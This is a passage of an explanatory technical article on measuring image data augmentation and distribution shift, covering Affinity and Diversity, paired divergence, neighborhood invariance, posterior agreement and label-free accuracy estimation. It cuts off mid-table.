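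$$p(y \mid x, \theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma \sim p(\gamma \mid \phi)}\big[p(y \mid T_\gamma(x), \theta)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ describes the range of transformations, such as the largest rotation angle. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one rotated copy and 0.3 on another, multiplying them gives a likelihood of 0.27, while averaging them gives 0.60. Averaging counts each original picture once, however many copies the computation uses. In practice, OPTIMA maximises a lower bound that averages the log probabilities instead, and learns $\phi$ together with the network.

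For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Matymov and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.090 without augmentation, 0.111 with a fixed augmentation and 0.014 with OPTIMA. OPTIMA changes both the range of transformations and how it counts them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the error came from overcounting. Overcounting also matters less in ordinary training, where the goal is a single best setting of the parameters. Without a prior or weight decay, counting every example five times doesn't change that setting.

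## A comparison of accuracy, likelihood and WAIC over hundreds of augmentations

Accuracy, the log-sum-exp score and WAIC can respond differently to the same transformation in constructed examples. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the three on trained networks over several hundred augmentations, in a study first posted as *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) and published in revised form in 2021. The study is mainly about why augmentation improves training, and the comparison takes up less than a page of the appendix.

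Engineers had followed two rules of thumb. The first was to keep the altered pictures realistic, so that they act as extra samples from the same source, although cutout and mixup break this rule and still help. The second was to make the altered pictures as varied as possible. Finding good augmentations by trial and error could take thousands of GPU hours, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues looked for one number to measure realism and another to measure variety.

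### Affinity and Diversity

Affinity compares a clean-trained model's accuracy on augmented and clean validation pictures. The 2020 version subtracts the two accuracies and the published version divides them:

$$\text{Affinity}_{2020} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}}), \qquad \text{Affinity}_{2021} = \frac{A(m, D'_{\text{val}})}{A(m, D_{\text{val}})}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $m$ is the clean-trained model, and $D'_{\text{val}}$ is the augmented validation set. An augmentation that leaves accuracy unchanged has an Affinity of 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. The CIFAR-10 network classified 89.7% of clean test images correctly, so a 15-point drop corresponds to a ratio of about 0.83. The two versions of the study use these thresholds for the same finding.

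For a single network, both definitions rank augmentations in the same order, because the clean accuracy is constant. They can rank two networks differently. If one network's accuracy falls from 90% to 72% and another's from 60% to 45%, the first has the larger drop (18 points against 15) but also the higher ratio (0.80 against 0.75).

A shift that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions doesn't change affinity. In the two-Gaussian example, affinity is 57.9/84.1 = 0.69 for the harmful move and 1 for the harmless one, although the divergence is 2 nats for both. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use a similar pair of Gaussians to argue that a measure of shift should depend on the model.

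Diversity expresses the second rule of thumb:

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{\text{final training loss with the augmentation}}{\text{final training loss on clean data}}$$

The 2020 version used only the numerator. Diversity is based on training loss because more varied pictures are harder to fit, but the loss also rises when an augmentation destroys information. Turning every CIFAR-10 picture plain grey would give a very high Diversity, since the training loss would stay at 2.30 or more, but the network would learn nothing about the classes. The augmentation's Affinity would be about 0.11, because the clean-trained model could only guess.

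Measuring Diversity requires training a network with the augmentation, and anyone who has done that can measure the network's test accuracy instead. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge the computation this takes and treat Diversity mainly as a tool for understanding. They also tried substitutes that require less training. The average loss over the first 10 of 222 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the final Diversity. On ImageNet, the loss over the first 12% of training had a rank correlation of 0.82.

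Another substitute is the entropy of the augmentation's random choices, which can be computed without any training. If an augmentation rotates half the pictures by a fixed angle, left or right at random, the entropy is 1.04 nats whether the angle is 5 degrees or 60, although 60 degrees is much harder to learn. So entropy tracked the training loss well for augmentations that differed only in their probabilities, and less clearly for rotations and shears of different sizes.

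### The experiments

For CIFAR-10, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations with WRN-28-2, a small residual network. They trained it for 78,000 steps from ten random starting points and averaged the results. For ImageNet, they tested over 220 augmentations (the paper gives both 223 and 225) with a ResNet-50. They trained one network per augmentation, so the ImageNet results have no error bars. They also tested 58 combinations of transformations on ImageNet.

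Two families make up 63% of the 204 augmentations. The first has 64 augmentations that add a square patch of Gaussian noise, in eight sizes and eight strengths. The second has 64 that combine left–right flips, crops and cutout, each applied with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A pattern within either family can therefore dominate a correlation over the whole set.

### Affinity against log-sum-exp and WAIC

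Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues include three scatter plots in their appendix, with one point per augmentation. Two plot Affinity against the mean log-sum-exp score of the augmented images, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The third plots Affinity against WAIC for CIFAR-10 only. In the main text, they write that both scores "have high correlation with Affinity". They report no correlation coefficient, but they released the plotted data, from which a reader could calculate one.

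They call the log-sum-exp score the "mean log likelihood" of the images, citing Grathwohl and colleagues. This is $\log p(x)$, not the probability of the correct label. The appendix omits the predictive log-likelihood, although they had already used all the necessary labels for Affinity.

According to the caption, all values are relative to the clean baseline, which has a value of 0. This fits the CIFAR-10 plots, where the log-sum-exp axis goes down to −3 and the WAIC axis to −4, but not the ImageNet plot, whose axis runs from 10 to 18 and probably shows raw scores. If the logits of a 1,000-class network average zero, the lowest possible log-sum-exp score is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, so raw scores between 10 and 18 are plausible.

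Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues do not explain how they calculated WAIC. They cite Watanabe, but his criterion uses the labelled training data, so altering the validation images could not change it. They probably used the ensemble WAIC score instead, because the caption describes WAIC as a correction to the log-sum-exp estimate. They also report WAIC only for CIFAR-10, where they had ten clean-trained networks, and not for ImageNet, where they had one, and they thank Alex Alemi, a co-author of the ensemble score.

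If this is right, the third plot adds little to the first. The ensemble score is the mean log-sum-exp score minus a variance. The two axes differ in length by only about one unit, so most of the change in WAIC is probably a change in the mean. The networks' unknown normalising constants would also distort the variance.

### Why the scores move together

Affinity and the log-sum-exp score both come from the same logits. Corruption often shrinks these logits and makes mistakes more likely.

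On CIFAR-10 the connection is probably even closer. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained with gradient descent, momentum and weight decay, which should keep the average logit near zero, so the score should depend only on the class probabilities. The first plot would then show that a network becomes less confident on the augmentations that make it less accurate, which is a sensible finding but not a finding about the density of images.

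Part of the agreement is simple arithmetic. Many of the CIFAR-10 augmentations differ only in the share of pictures they alter. For example, the list contains a 60-degree rotation at ten probabilities from 10% to 100%. If a share $p$ of the pictures is rotated, any average over the pictures is

$$\text{average}(p) = (1 - p) \times \text{clean average} + p \times \text{rotated average}$$

Every such average changes linearly with $p$. The table uses invented values and assumes that the rotation leaves black corners, which darken the image.

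| Share rotated | Accuracy | Affinity | Mean log-sum-exp | Mean brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 76.5% | 0.85 | 9.25 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 63.0% | 0.70 | 8.50 | 0.450 |
| 100% | 36.0% | 0.40 | 7.00 | 0.400 |

Affinity has a perfect correlation with the log-sum-exp score here, and also with brightness, which has no connection to the classifier. The same holds for the ensemble WAIC score, because it too is an average over pictures. Within such a family, a high correlation shows only that both quantities go down when a picture is rotated. (In practice, the random choice of pictures adds a little noise.)

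This arithmetic doesn't apply to the single transformations on ImageNet, because they altered every picture, but they varied in strength, which has a similar effect. Suppose strength takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two scores each fall by one unit per step, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. Their correlation over all strengths is 0.89, but at any fixed strength it is zero. A better test would compare different transformations that cause the same drop in accuracy, or remove the effect of strength before calculating the correlation. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) takes the second approach in a related setting, correlating measures of synthetic training pictures with an object detector's performance both directly and after removing the effect of the number of synthetic pictures added.

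The agreement in the plots is somewhat informative, because it isn't guaranteed for every shift. In the two-Gaussian example, the harmful move lowers Affinity but can raise the log-sum-exp score. Apparently few of the augmentations had this effect on the two image networks. So for either network, ranking augmentations by the mean log-sum-exp score should give roughly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, without needing labels.

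### Single pictures and other networks

Each point in the plots is an average over thousands of pictures, and a correlation between averages need not hold for individual pictures. Suppose accuracy is 85% and the mean score is 9 under a mild blur, and accuracy is 50% and the mean score is 6 under a heavy blur. Among pictures with the same blur, the score could still be unrelated to whether the classifier is right. It would then be useless for picking out mistakes on heavily blurred pictures.

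The result may not carry over to other networks either. Because of the free function $c(x)$, two networks can have identical Affinities and unrelated log-sum-exp scores. The agreement therefore depends on how the network was trained, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used one design and one training recipe per dataset. Both networks are also small by current standards and were trained only on their own dataset. Photographs from the web include plenty of blur and noise, so a model trained on them may have an Affinity close to 1 for these augmentations, which would leave less variation for any score to track.

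### Large shifts that help training

A low Affinity means that a frozen network does badly on the augmented pictures, but training on those pictures can still improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, three kinds of augmentation had an Affinity below 0.83 and raised test accuracy by more than two points: rotating half the pictures by 45 degrees, cutting out a 16-by-16-pixel square, and combinations of flips, crops and cutout. Among the augmentations that improved accuracy, Affinity poorly predicted the size of the improvement.

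The table gives the test accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained with various augmentations. For the last column, training switched to clean images partway through, at whichever time gave the best validation accuracy.

| Augmentation in training | Used throughout | Switched off partway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| Blur, every picture | 54% | 89% |
| Upside down, every picture | 40% | 90% |
| Upside down, half the pictures | 90% | 91% |
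| 60-degree rotation, every picture | 41% | 91% |
| 60-degree rotation, 90% of pictures | 90% | 91% |
| 60-degree rotation, half the pictures | 92% | 92% |
| Left–right flip, every picture | 89% | 92% |
| Left–right flip, half the pictures | 93% | 93% |
| Cutout, every picture | 92% | 92% |
| Flip half the pictures, crop and cut out all | 96% | 96% |

The rotations are the clearest case. When the share of rotated pictures rises from 90% to 100%, the drop in Affinity grows by only a ninth, because it is proportional to the share, but the accuracy after training falls from 90% to 41%. The network learns to classify the upright pictures in the test set if even a tenth of its training pictures are upright, but at a share of 100% it trains on none. Affinity can't capture this difference because it is measured on a network trained only on upright pictures.

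Switching the augmentation off so that the network finishes training on clean pictures repairs most of the damage. Flipping every picture upside down lowers accuracy by about 50 points if it continues throughout training, but does no harm if it stops after the first third. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also write that flipping every picture left to right, then stopping at the right time, gives higher accuracy than flipping half of them throughout. In their appendix, however, the first method reaches 92% and the second 93%.

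Augmentation normally alters each picture anew every time it comes up in training. In another experiment, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture once and reused that version throughout, so the number of distinct pictures was the same as in clean training. Nearly every augmentation then gave a lower test accuracy than clean training, and the few gains, all from versions of cropping, were smaller than the standard error. Affinity is calculated without the augmented training set, so it is the same for both procedures and can't explain why only the usual one helps. The researchers conclude that augmentation works by increasing the number of distinct training examples.

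An augmentation's usefulness also depends on the test images. Networks trained with high-Affinity, high-Diversity augmentations tended to do best on ImageNetV2, its CIFAR-10 counterpart CIFAR-10.1, and many corruptions. But networks trained on patches of Gaussian noise did better on noisy images than expected from their Affinity and Diversity. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) tested an augmentation that changes the colours of medical images. Applying it to 30% of training images raised balanced accuracy on shifted data from 0.395 to 0.544, and applying it to all of them made almost no further difference. On data from the original distribution, however, applying it to all training images scored more than 0.02 below the best setting for each dataset on eight of twelve datasets.

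### The rule for pairs of augmentations

Neither Affinity nor Diversity predicts test accuracy alone, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues propose that the two predict it together. Test accuracy is higher with higher Affinity when Diversity is fixed, and usually higher with higher Diversity when Affinity is fixed. They test this on pairs of augmentations by checking whether the one with the higher test accuracy also has the higher Affinity or the higher Diversity. It does in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet.

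These percentages look better than they are, because the rule is easy to satisfy. It fails only if the more accurate augmentation is lower on both measures. If the measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, that would happen in a quarter of pairs, so 75% would satisfy the rule. If the augmentation with more Affinity always had less Diversity, every pair would satisfy it, whatever the accuracies. If the measures were normally distributed and unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.9 between them, 93% of pairs would satisfy it.

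Affinity and Diversity tend to be opposed, since a stronger transformation is usually harder for the clean-trained network and harder to fit in training. The right baseline therefore lies between 75% and 100%. Only pairs in which one augmentation is higher on both measures can break the rule, so these are the informative pairs. The next table shows how often the augmentation that is higher on both would be less accurate, for different shares of informative pairs. A figure of 50% would mean that the two measures are no better than chance.

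| Informative pairs, as a share of all pairs | Wrong on CIFAR-10 | Wrong on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 25% |
| 5% | 18% | 50% |

The paper does not report this share. If it is close to one half, the rule is impressive. Even then, the rule does not cover pairs in which one augmentation has more Affinity and the other more Diversity, such as a small and a large rotation, and engineers often face this choice.

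The 204 augmentations form 20,706 pairs, but these are not independent evidence, since many compare nearly identical augmentations or a harmless crop with a severely damaging blur. On ImageNet, the best augmentation improved accuracy by only about 0.6 points and many reduced it, so there the rule mostly identifies which of two harmful augmentations does less damage.

### Later uses and tests

*DivAug* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) applied the difference version of Affinity to four automatic methods of choosing augmentations. It also introduced another measure of diversity, the variance of a clean-trained network's class probabilities over several altered copies of a picture. This measure needs neither labels nor a new training run for each augmentation, and it correlated closely with the training-loss measure.

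With a WRN-40-2 network on CIFAR-10, standard flips, crops and cutout gave an accuracy of 94.7%. RandAugment raised this to 96.1%, AutoAugment to 96.3%, Fast AutoAugment to 96.4%, and Liu and colleagues' own method, DivAug, to 96.9%. DivAug had the highest diversity and the lowest Affinity. RandAugment was more diverse than AutoAugment but gained less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its lower Affinity, although DivAug did best with the lowest Affinity of all. They suggest there may be a "sweet spot" between the two measures. In both comparisons the more diverse method had lower Affinity, so either outcome would have satisfied the rule for pairs, and the results don't test it.

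Other researchers have applied the definitions in new fields. *Data Augmentation on Graphs* (2022) adopts both ratios unchanged for networks that classify graphs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) lists affinity and diversity among the most critical measures of an augmentation, but notes that some authors define affinity by distance in a feature space rather than accuracy. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) measures diversity by the entropy of the choice of transformation, much like the easily computed substitute in the original study.

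*Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "affinity" for a different quantity, whose values can't be compared with the accuracy ratio. The paper averages the distance that each class's centre moves in a text model's feature space, and takes the reciprocal. If the centres move by 0.5 on average, the affinity is 2, and if they don't move at all it is infinite. An augmentation that pushes half of a class one way and half the other would leave the centre in place, even if a classifier then got every example wrong.

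*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports how well a score comparable to Affinity and Diversity correlates with training benefit. The study altered a language model's internal activations to generate text showing unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, and trained detectors on that text. Across 112 configurations, the more reliably the text showed the intended behaviour, the worse the detectors tended to perform. A score that combined this success rate with coherence and diversity correlated positively with detector performance on every dataset, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49, so the score explained at most about a quarter of the variance. The score's ingredients differ from Affinity and Diversity, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that two or three summary numbers leave much of the benefit unexplained.

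The benefit also depends on the model being trained. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) compared two ways of augmenting camera images for robot-control models, a random overlay and a random shift. For the model π0.5, the success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 73.9% without augmentation, 78.9% with the shift and 81.7% with the overlay. For GR00T N1.5, the shift did better than the overlay, raising the rate from 66.0% to 76.0%. For each model, combining the two augmentations was worse than using the shift alone.

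## Comparing a model's outputs on an input and on its transformed copy

Affinity compares an average over clean pictures with an average over their altered copies, without matching each copy to its original. Matching them lets us compare the model's two predictions for each picture directly, without labels or a probability density for the inputs.

### Thirty changed answers and no change in accuracy

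Suppose we brighten 100 pictures, which makes the dark ones easier to recognise and washes out some of the light ones. The classifier chooses between two classes and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9.

| | Right after brightening | Wrong after brightening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so Affinity is 1. The NLL is 0.545 both times, and the calibration error is also unchanged. Yet the classifier changed its answer on 30 pictures. From the totals alone, we could only have said that between 0 and 40 answers changed.

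Whether it matters which clean result is matched with which perturbed result depends on the purpose. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) keeps a model's clean and perturbed results fixed and changes how they are paired within each class. The counts per class turn out to be enough for certain bounds on reliability, while matching the results for individual pictures helps in choosing which pictures to use in expensive physical tests.

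*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) argues for counting changed answers when engineers compress a language model. It defines "flips" as answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, so counting flips requires labels, while counting all changed answers does not.

### The paired divergence

A count of changed answers misses the blurred cat, which the classifier still calls a cat but with much less confidence. The paired divergence compares the whole distributions:

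$$D(x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x) \log \frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(k \mid a(x))}$$

where $a$ is the transformation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean prediction to the transformed one. It is 0.31 nats for the blurred cat and 0.87 for the rotated one.

Under one condition, the divergence has a very concrete meaning. If the clean outputs are the true label probabilities and the transformed pictures keep their labels, then

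$$\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid a(x))\big] = D(x)$$

so the average divergence is exactly the rise in NLL. The classifier in the two-Gaussian example meets the condition. Its average divergence is 0.830 under the harmful move, which matches the rise in NLL, and zero under the harmless one.

The equality fails for real classifiers because they don't output the true probabilities. On the brightened pictures, each changed answer has a divergence of 1.76, and the average over all the pictures is 0.53, but the NLL did not rise. Half of the changes corrected a mistake, and the divergence is the same for a correction as for a new mistake.

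### From divergence to changed answers

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it relates more simply to changed answers. If the top class leads the next by $m$ on the original input, the answer can't change unless the distance is at least $m/2$. For the clean cat image, the top class leads by 0.73, so a change needs a distance of at least 0.36. Both copies exceed that, the blurred one at 0.38 and the rotated one at 0.62, but only the rotated copy changes class.

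Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared divergence with changes in the top-choice token across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. It tracked the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a conversion factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. The square root appears because a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in the logits shifts the gap between the top two choices in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. This reasoning applies whatever changed the logits, but the ratio of 1.05 was measured on altered models and may not hold for blurred pictures.

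Divergences also mislead when the outputs are nearly flat. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, give an example using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two models each predict the same class for an input and its transformed copy, the first with high confidence and the second with a probability barely above those of the other classes. The divergence is 0.076 for the first model and 0.019 for the second, so the second looks more invariant. Their alternative, effective invariance, is the geometric mean of the two confidences if the predicted classes match and zero if they don't. It is 0.630 for the first model and 0.112 for the second.

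Across 150 ImageNet models, effective invariance correlated with accuracy at 0.91 or higher on each of four datasets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which should correlate negatively with accuracy, had a correlation of −0.86 on the ordinary validation images but between −0.30 and 0.13 on the three shifted sets. Average confidence alone did worse than effective invariance, which suggests that the confidence included in effective invariance does not fully explain its correlation with accuracy.

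### Neighborhood invariance

Photographs from a new source have no clean originals to pair with. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, get round this by making altered copies of the new inputs themselves. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a type of transformation and a maximum strength, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees.
2. For each unlabelled test input, draw ten random transformations and add the unaltered input, which gives 11 versions.
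3. Classify every version.
4. Find the most common class and take the share of versions that fall in it.
5. Average this share over the test inputs.

For one input $x$ and $N$ versions $g_i(x)$, the score is

$$\mu(x) = \max_j \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\big[\text{class of } g_i(x) = j\big]$$

If the classifier labels eight of the 11 versions of a cat image "cat", two "dog" and one "chicken", the score is 0.73. The score would be the same if it labeled eight of them "chicken". The method needs only the predicted classes, so it works on a model that one can query but not inspect.

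Ng and colleagues tested the invariance measure on 4,644 models that classify images, product reviews or pairs of sentences. They ranked the models by invariance and by accuracy, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.72 means that 86% of pairs are in the same order. The table compares models trained on the same data and tested on other data. The image results use random mixtures of standard augmentations, and the text results use a method that corrupts words and lets another model reconstruct them. The last column shows the better of two rival scores based on a confidence threshold.

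| Models and shifted data | Neighborhood invariance | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, standard shifts | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet models, ImageNet-A | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 and similar collections | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| House numbers and digits | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.58 |

These are good rankings for a score that uses no labels. They get worse when the pool mixes different kinds of text model: there the confidence threshold reached 0.66 on reviews and 0.64 on sentence pairs, against 0.59 and 0.30 for invariance. (Ng and colleagues also predict accuracy itself by regression, which demands more of the score than a ranking does.)

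A poorly chosen transformation can make invariance a misleading guide to accuracy. On house numbers and digits, flips and crops gave a τ of −0.32, so more invariant models tended to be less accurate. A mirrored or cropped digit may belong to no class, so even a good classifier need not classify it the same way as the original. Ng and colleagues suggest checking how much the transformation raises the entropy of the model's outputs. In their tests, transformations worked about equally well until the average rise reached around 0.1, and failed beyond that.

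τ also depends on distance from the training data. In a toy problem with 200 small networks and data placed around a 16-dimensional sphere, τ was high near the training data, about zero at an angle of 45 degrees, and negative on the far side. The confidence threshold failed in the same way.

The confidence of a single prediction already predicts much of the consistency between outputs, because a small change to the input rarely overturns a large gap between logits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests whether the extra computation needed to measure consistency is still useful, using six mild alterations, including rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Consistency on clean pictures added nothing to a prediction of shifted accuracy once clean accuracy was taken into account. It did add information on adversarial inputs, and the paper recommends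 saving consistency checks for cases where confidence is known to be corrupted.

### Posterior agreement

Neighborhood invariance discards the probabilities, and the paired divergence depends on the temperature. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Torcinovich et al., 2025) proposes a score that uses the logits but adjusts the temperature.

In posterior agreement, a hypothesis assigns a class to every picture, so 100 pictures and two classes give $2^{100}$ hypotheses. The logits for the clean pictures define one distribution over these hypotheses, in which each has a weight of $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the logits of its assigned classes. The logits for the transformed pictures define a second distribution. Posterior agreement measures how much the two distributions overlap by multiplying the two probabilities of each hypothesis and adding up the products.

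Nobody has to list the hypotheses, because the sum splits into one factor per picture. With $K$ classes and $N$ pictures,

$$\text{PA} = \max_{\beta \ge 0} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^N \log\Big(K \sum_k p_\beta(k \mid x_n)\, p_\beta(k \mid a(x_n))\Big)$$

where $p_\beta$ is the softmax at temperature $1/\beta$. The inner sum is the probability that two labels match if we draw one from each prediction. Equal probabilities for all classes give a score of 0, and complete, confident agreement gives $\log K$. Raising $\beta$ sharpens both predictions, which improves the score where they agree and worsens it where they don't. Since the method picks the best $\beta$, doubling all of a network's logits has no effect on its score.

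In the two-class case with equal logit gaps, we can solve for the best $\beta$. If a share $f$ of the answers changes, with $f$ below one half, the result is

$$\text{PA} = \log 2 + f \log f + (1 - f) \log(1 - f)$$

The first classifier changes 30% of its answers when the pictures are brightened, and its posterior agreement is 0.08 out of a possible 0.69. A second classifier, which gets ten pictures wrong that it previously got right and changes no other answers, scores 0.37. Posterior agreement therefore rates the second classifier as far more robust, although it is the only one that lost accuracy.

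### What should a robustness score measure?

Carvalho and colleagues require two properties of a robustness score. It should not increase as the model responds more strongly to a growing shift, and it should separate models by their response to the shift alone, not by how well they do the task. Accuracy mixes task performance with response to the shift, and it can't register changes that cancel out. They tested posterior agreement on adversarial attacks and domain shifts, varying the type and size of the shift and the share of inputs affected. They report that it distinguishes between models better than accuracy-based scores do.

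The first requirement is sensible if "response" means the change in the model's outputs, but wrong as a rule about the nominal strength of the transformation. A handwritten 0 looks odd after a quarter turn and normal again after a half turn, so a good score should recover. Posterior agreement itself rose slightly in one of the paper's domain-shift tests when five factors of the images had changed.

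Posterior agreement doesn't fully meet the second demand. A network that always outputs the logits 0 and 0 doesn't respond to any shift, and neither does one that always outputs 1 and 0. Yet the first scores 0, while the second approaches the maximum of 0.69 as $\beta$ grows. Confidence can affect the score even when the two versions of the data are identical. In theory, every classifier without ties then approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. But if the search for $\beta$ stopped at 1, a logit gap of 4 would score 0.66 and a gap of 1.1 only 0.22.

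I doubt that the second demand is what most users want anyway.

 

If sharpening raises a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 95%, at least 15% of its answers must have changed. In the two-class case, its posterior agreement is then at most 0.27, well below that of a classifier that kept all its mistakes. The score is therefore useful as a diagnostic reported next to accuracy, but using it as a target would penalize improvements like this one.

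### Constant answers and changed labels

A classifier that predicts "cat" for every input has a paired divergence of 0 and a neighborhood invariance of 1, the best possible values, but its accuracy on ten balanced classes is 10%. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters in practice because Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards a constant output as inputs move away from the training data, so under a severe shift a model's predictions can become more stable while becoming less informative.

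*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports a milder form of the problem in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers reordered the options and counted the questions on which the model's chosen option changed. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, this flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, which suggests that it could substitute well for labels. They then reduced the flip rate by combining the model's probabilities for each ordering and its reverse. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer under every ordering rose by 6.2 points. Despite the strong correlation across existing models, making a model more stable did not make it equally more accurate.

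If the transformation preserves the labels, accuracy can't change by more than the share of answers that change. A classifier that is 90% accurate on clean pictures and changes 3% of its answers under blur is therefore at least 87% accurate on the blurred ones. Calculating this bound requires no new labels. The constant classifier never changes its answer, so its accuracy stays at 10%.

Paired scores, which compare a model's outputs on an input and on its transformed copy, can mislead when the transformation changes the correct class. If a classifier correctly reads an upside-down 6 as a 9, every paired score counts the change against it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the opposite error, in which the true class changes but the classifier's output does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*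 (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such inputs for networks whose predictions were proven to stay the same under small changes. They kept their alterations within the range the proof covered, but human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class. Defences against ordinary adversarial inputs made networks less accurate on these images.

Ng and colleagues suggest checking the entropy of the outputs. This can reveal a transformation that destroys labels, but not one that swaps them, because a good classifier is as confident about a 9 made from a 6 as about any other 9. Someone has to look at the transformed images to detect swapped labels.

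## Predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels

Neighborhood invariance ranks models, but a user deciding whether to rely on a classifier usually wants an estimate of its accuracy. Several scores can estimate accuracy without labels, most of them using only the classifier's outputs. The estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but in one comparison a widely used method was off by more than 40.

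### Fitting a line to corrupted test sets

The most common procedure uses artificial shifts to convert a score into an accuracy:

1. Take labelled clean pictures that the classifier did not train on.
2. Make many transformed versions of the whole set, with different corruptions and strengths.
3. On each version, compute the classifier's accuracy and a score that needs no labels.
4. Fit a line that predicts the accuracy from the score.
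5. Compute the score on the new unlabelled set and read the accuracy off the line.

Each version counts as one data point, so 19 corruptions at five strengths give 95 points. In this invented example, the score is the average confidence.

| Labelled set | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 90% |
| Mild blur | 0.90 | 80% |
| Noise | 0.80 | 60% |
| Heavy blur | 0.70 | 40% |

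Along the line relating accuracy to average confidence, accuracy falls by two points for every one-point drop in confidence. For an unlabelled set with an average confidence of 0.85, the line predicts an accuracy of 70%. This prediction is correct only if the new set lies on the same line, which nobody can check without labels.

Researchers call this task automated model evaluation, or AutoEval. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) extends it to detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, and also builds its labelled sets from corruptions of varying severity. "AutoEval" can also mean using a language model's answers in place of the missing labels. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that such estimates carry no guarantee. In its example, models chosen this way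 missed their performance target, and missed it by more when the model supplying the answers was worse.

### Average confidence and the difference of confidences

A classifier's average confidence is already an estimate of its accuracy, and a correct one if the classifier is calibrated on the new data. Under a shift it is usually too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct it by assuming that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does:

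$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{clean}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

They call the term in brackets the difference of confidences. In the example above, average confidence gives an estimate of 85%, the formula gives 90 − (95 − 85) = 80%, and the fitted line gives 70%.

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 kinds of ImageNet network on six natural shifts. Using average confidence as the predicted accuracy gave an average error of 9.2 points. Using the drop in average confidence as the predicted drop in accuracy gave an error of 7.2, and fitting a line to that difference of confidences on corrupted pictures reduced the error to 5.0. Once a line is fitted, it matters little whether the input is average confidence or the difference. For one classifier and a fixed list of classes, the two differ only by a constant, so a line gives the same prediction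 from either.

Both scores can also move in the wrong direction. In the two-Gaussian example, the harmful move puts many points further from the boundary, so average confidence rises from 84% to 91% even though accuracy falls.

### Feature distances, and lines that fail on natural shifts

Another approach measures how far the new pictures lie from the clean ones in the network's feature space, and predicts a larger drop for a larger distance. The Fréchet distance compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets of features:

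$$\|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar pictures are within each set with how similar they are across the sets. Guillory and colleagues fitted lines for both on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Estimate | On other corruptions | On natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
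| Clean accuracy, unchanged | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence, no line | 7.6 | 9.2 |
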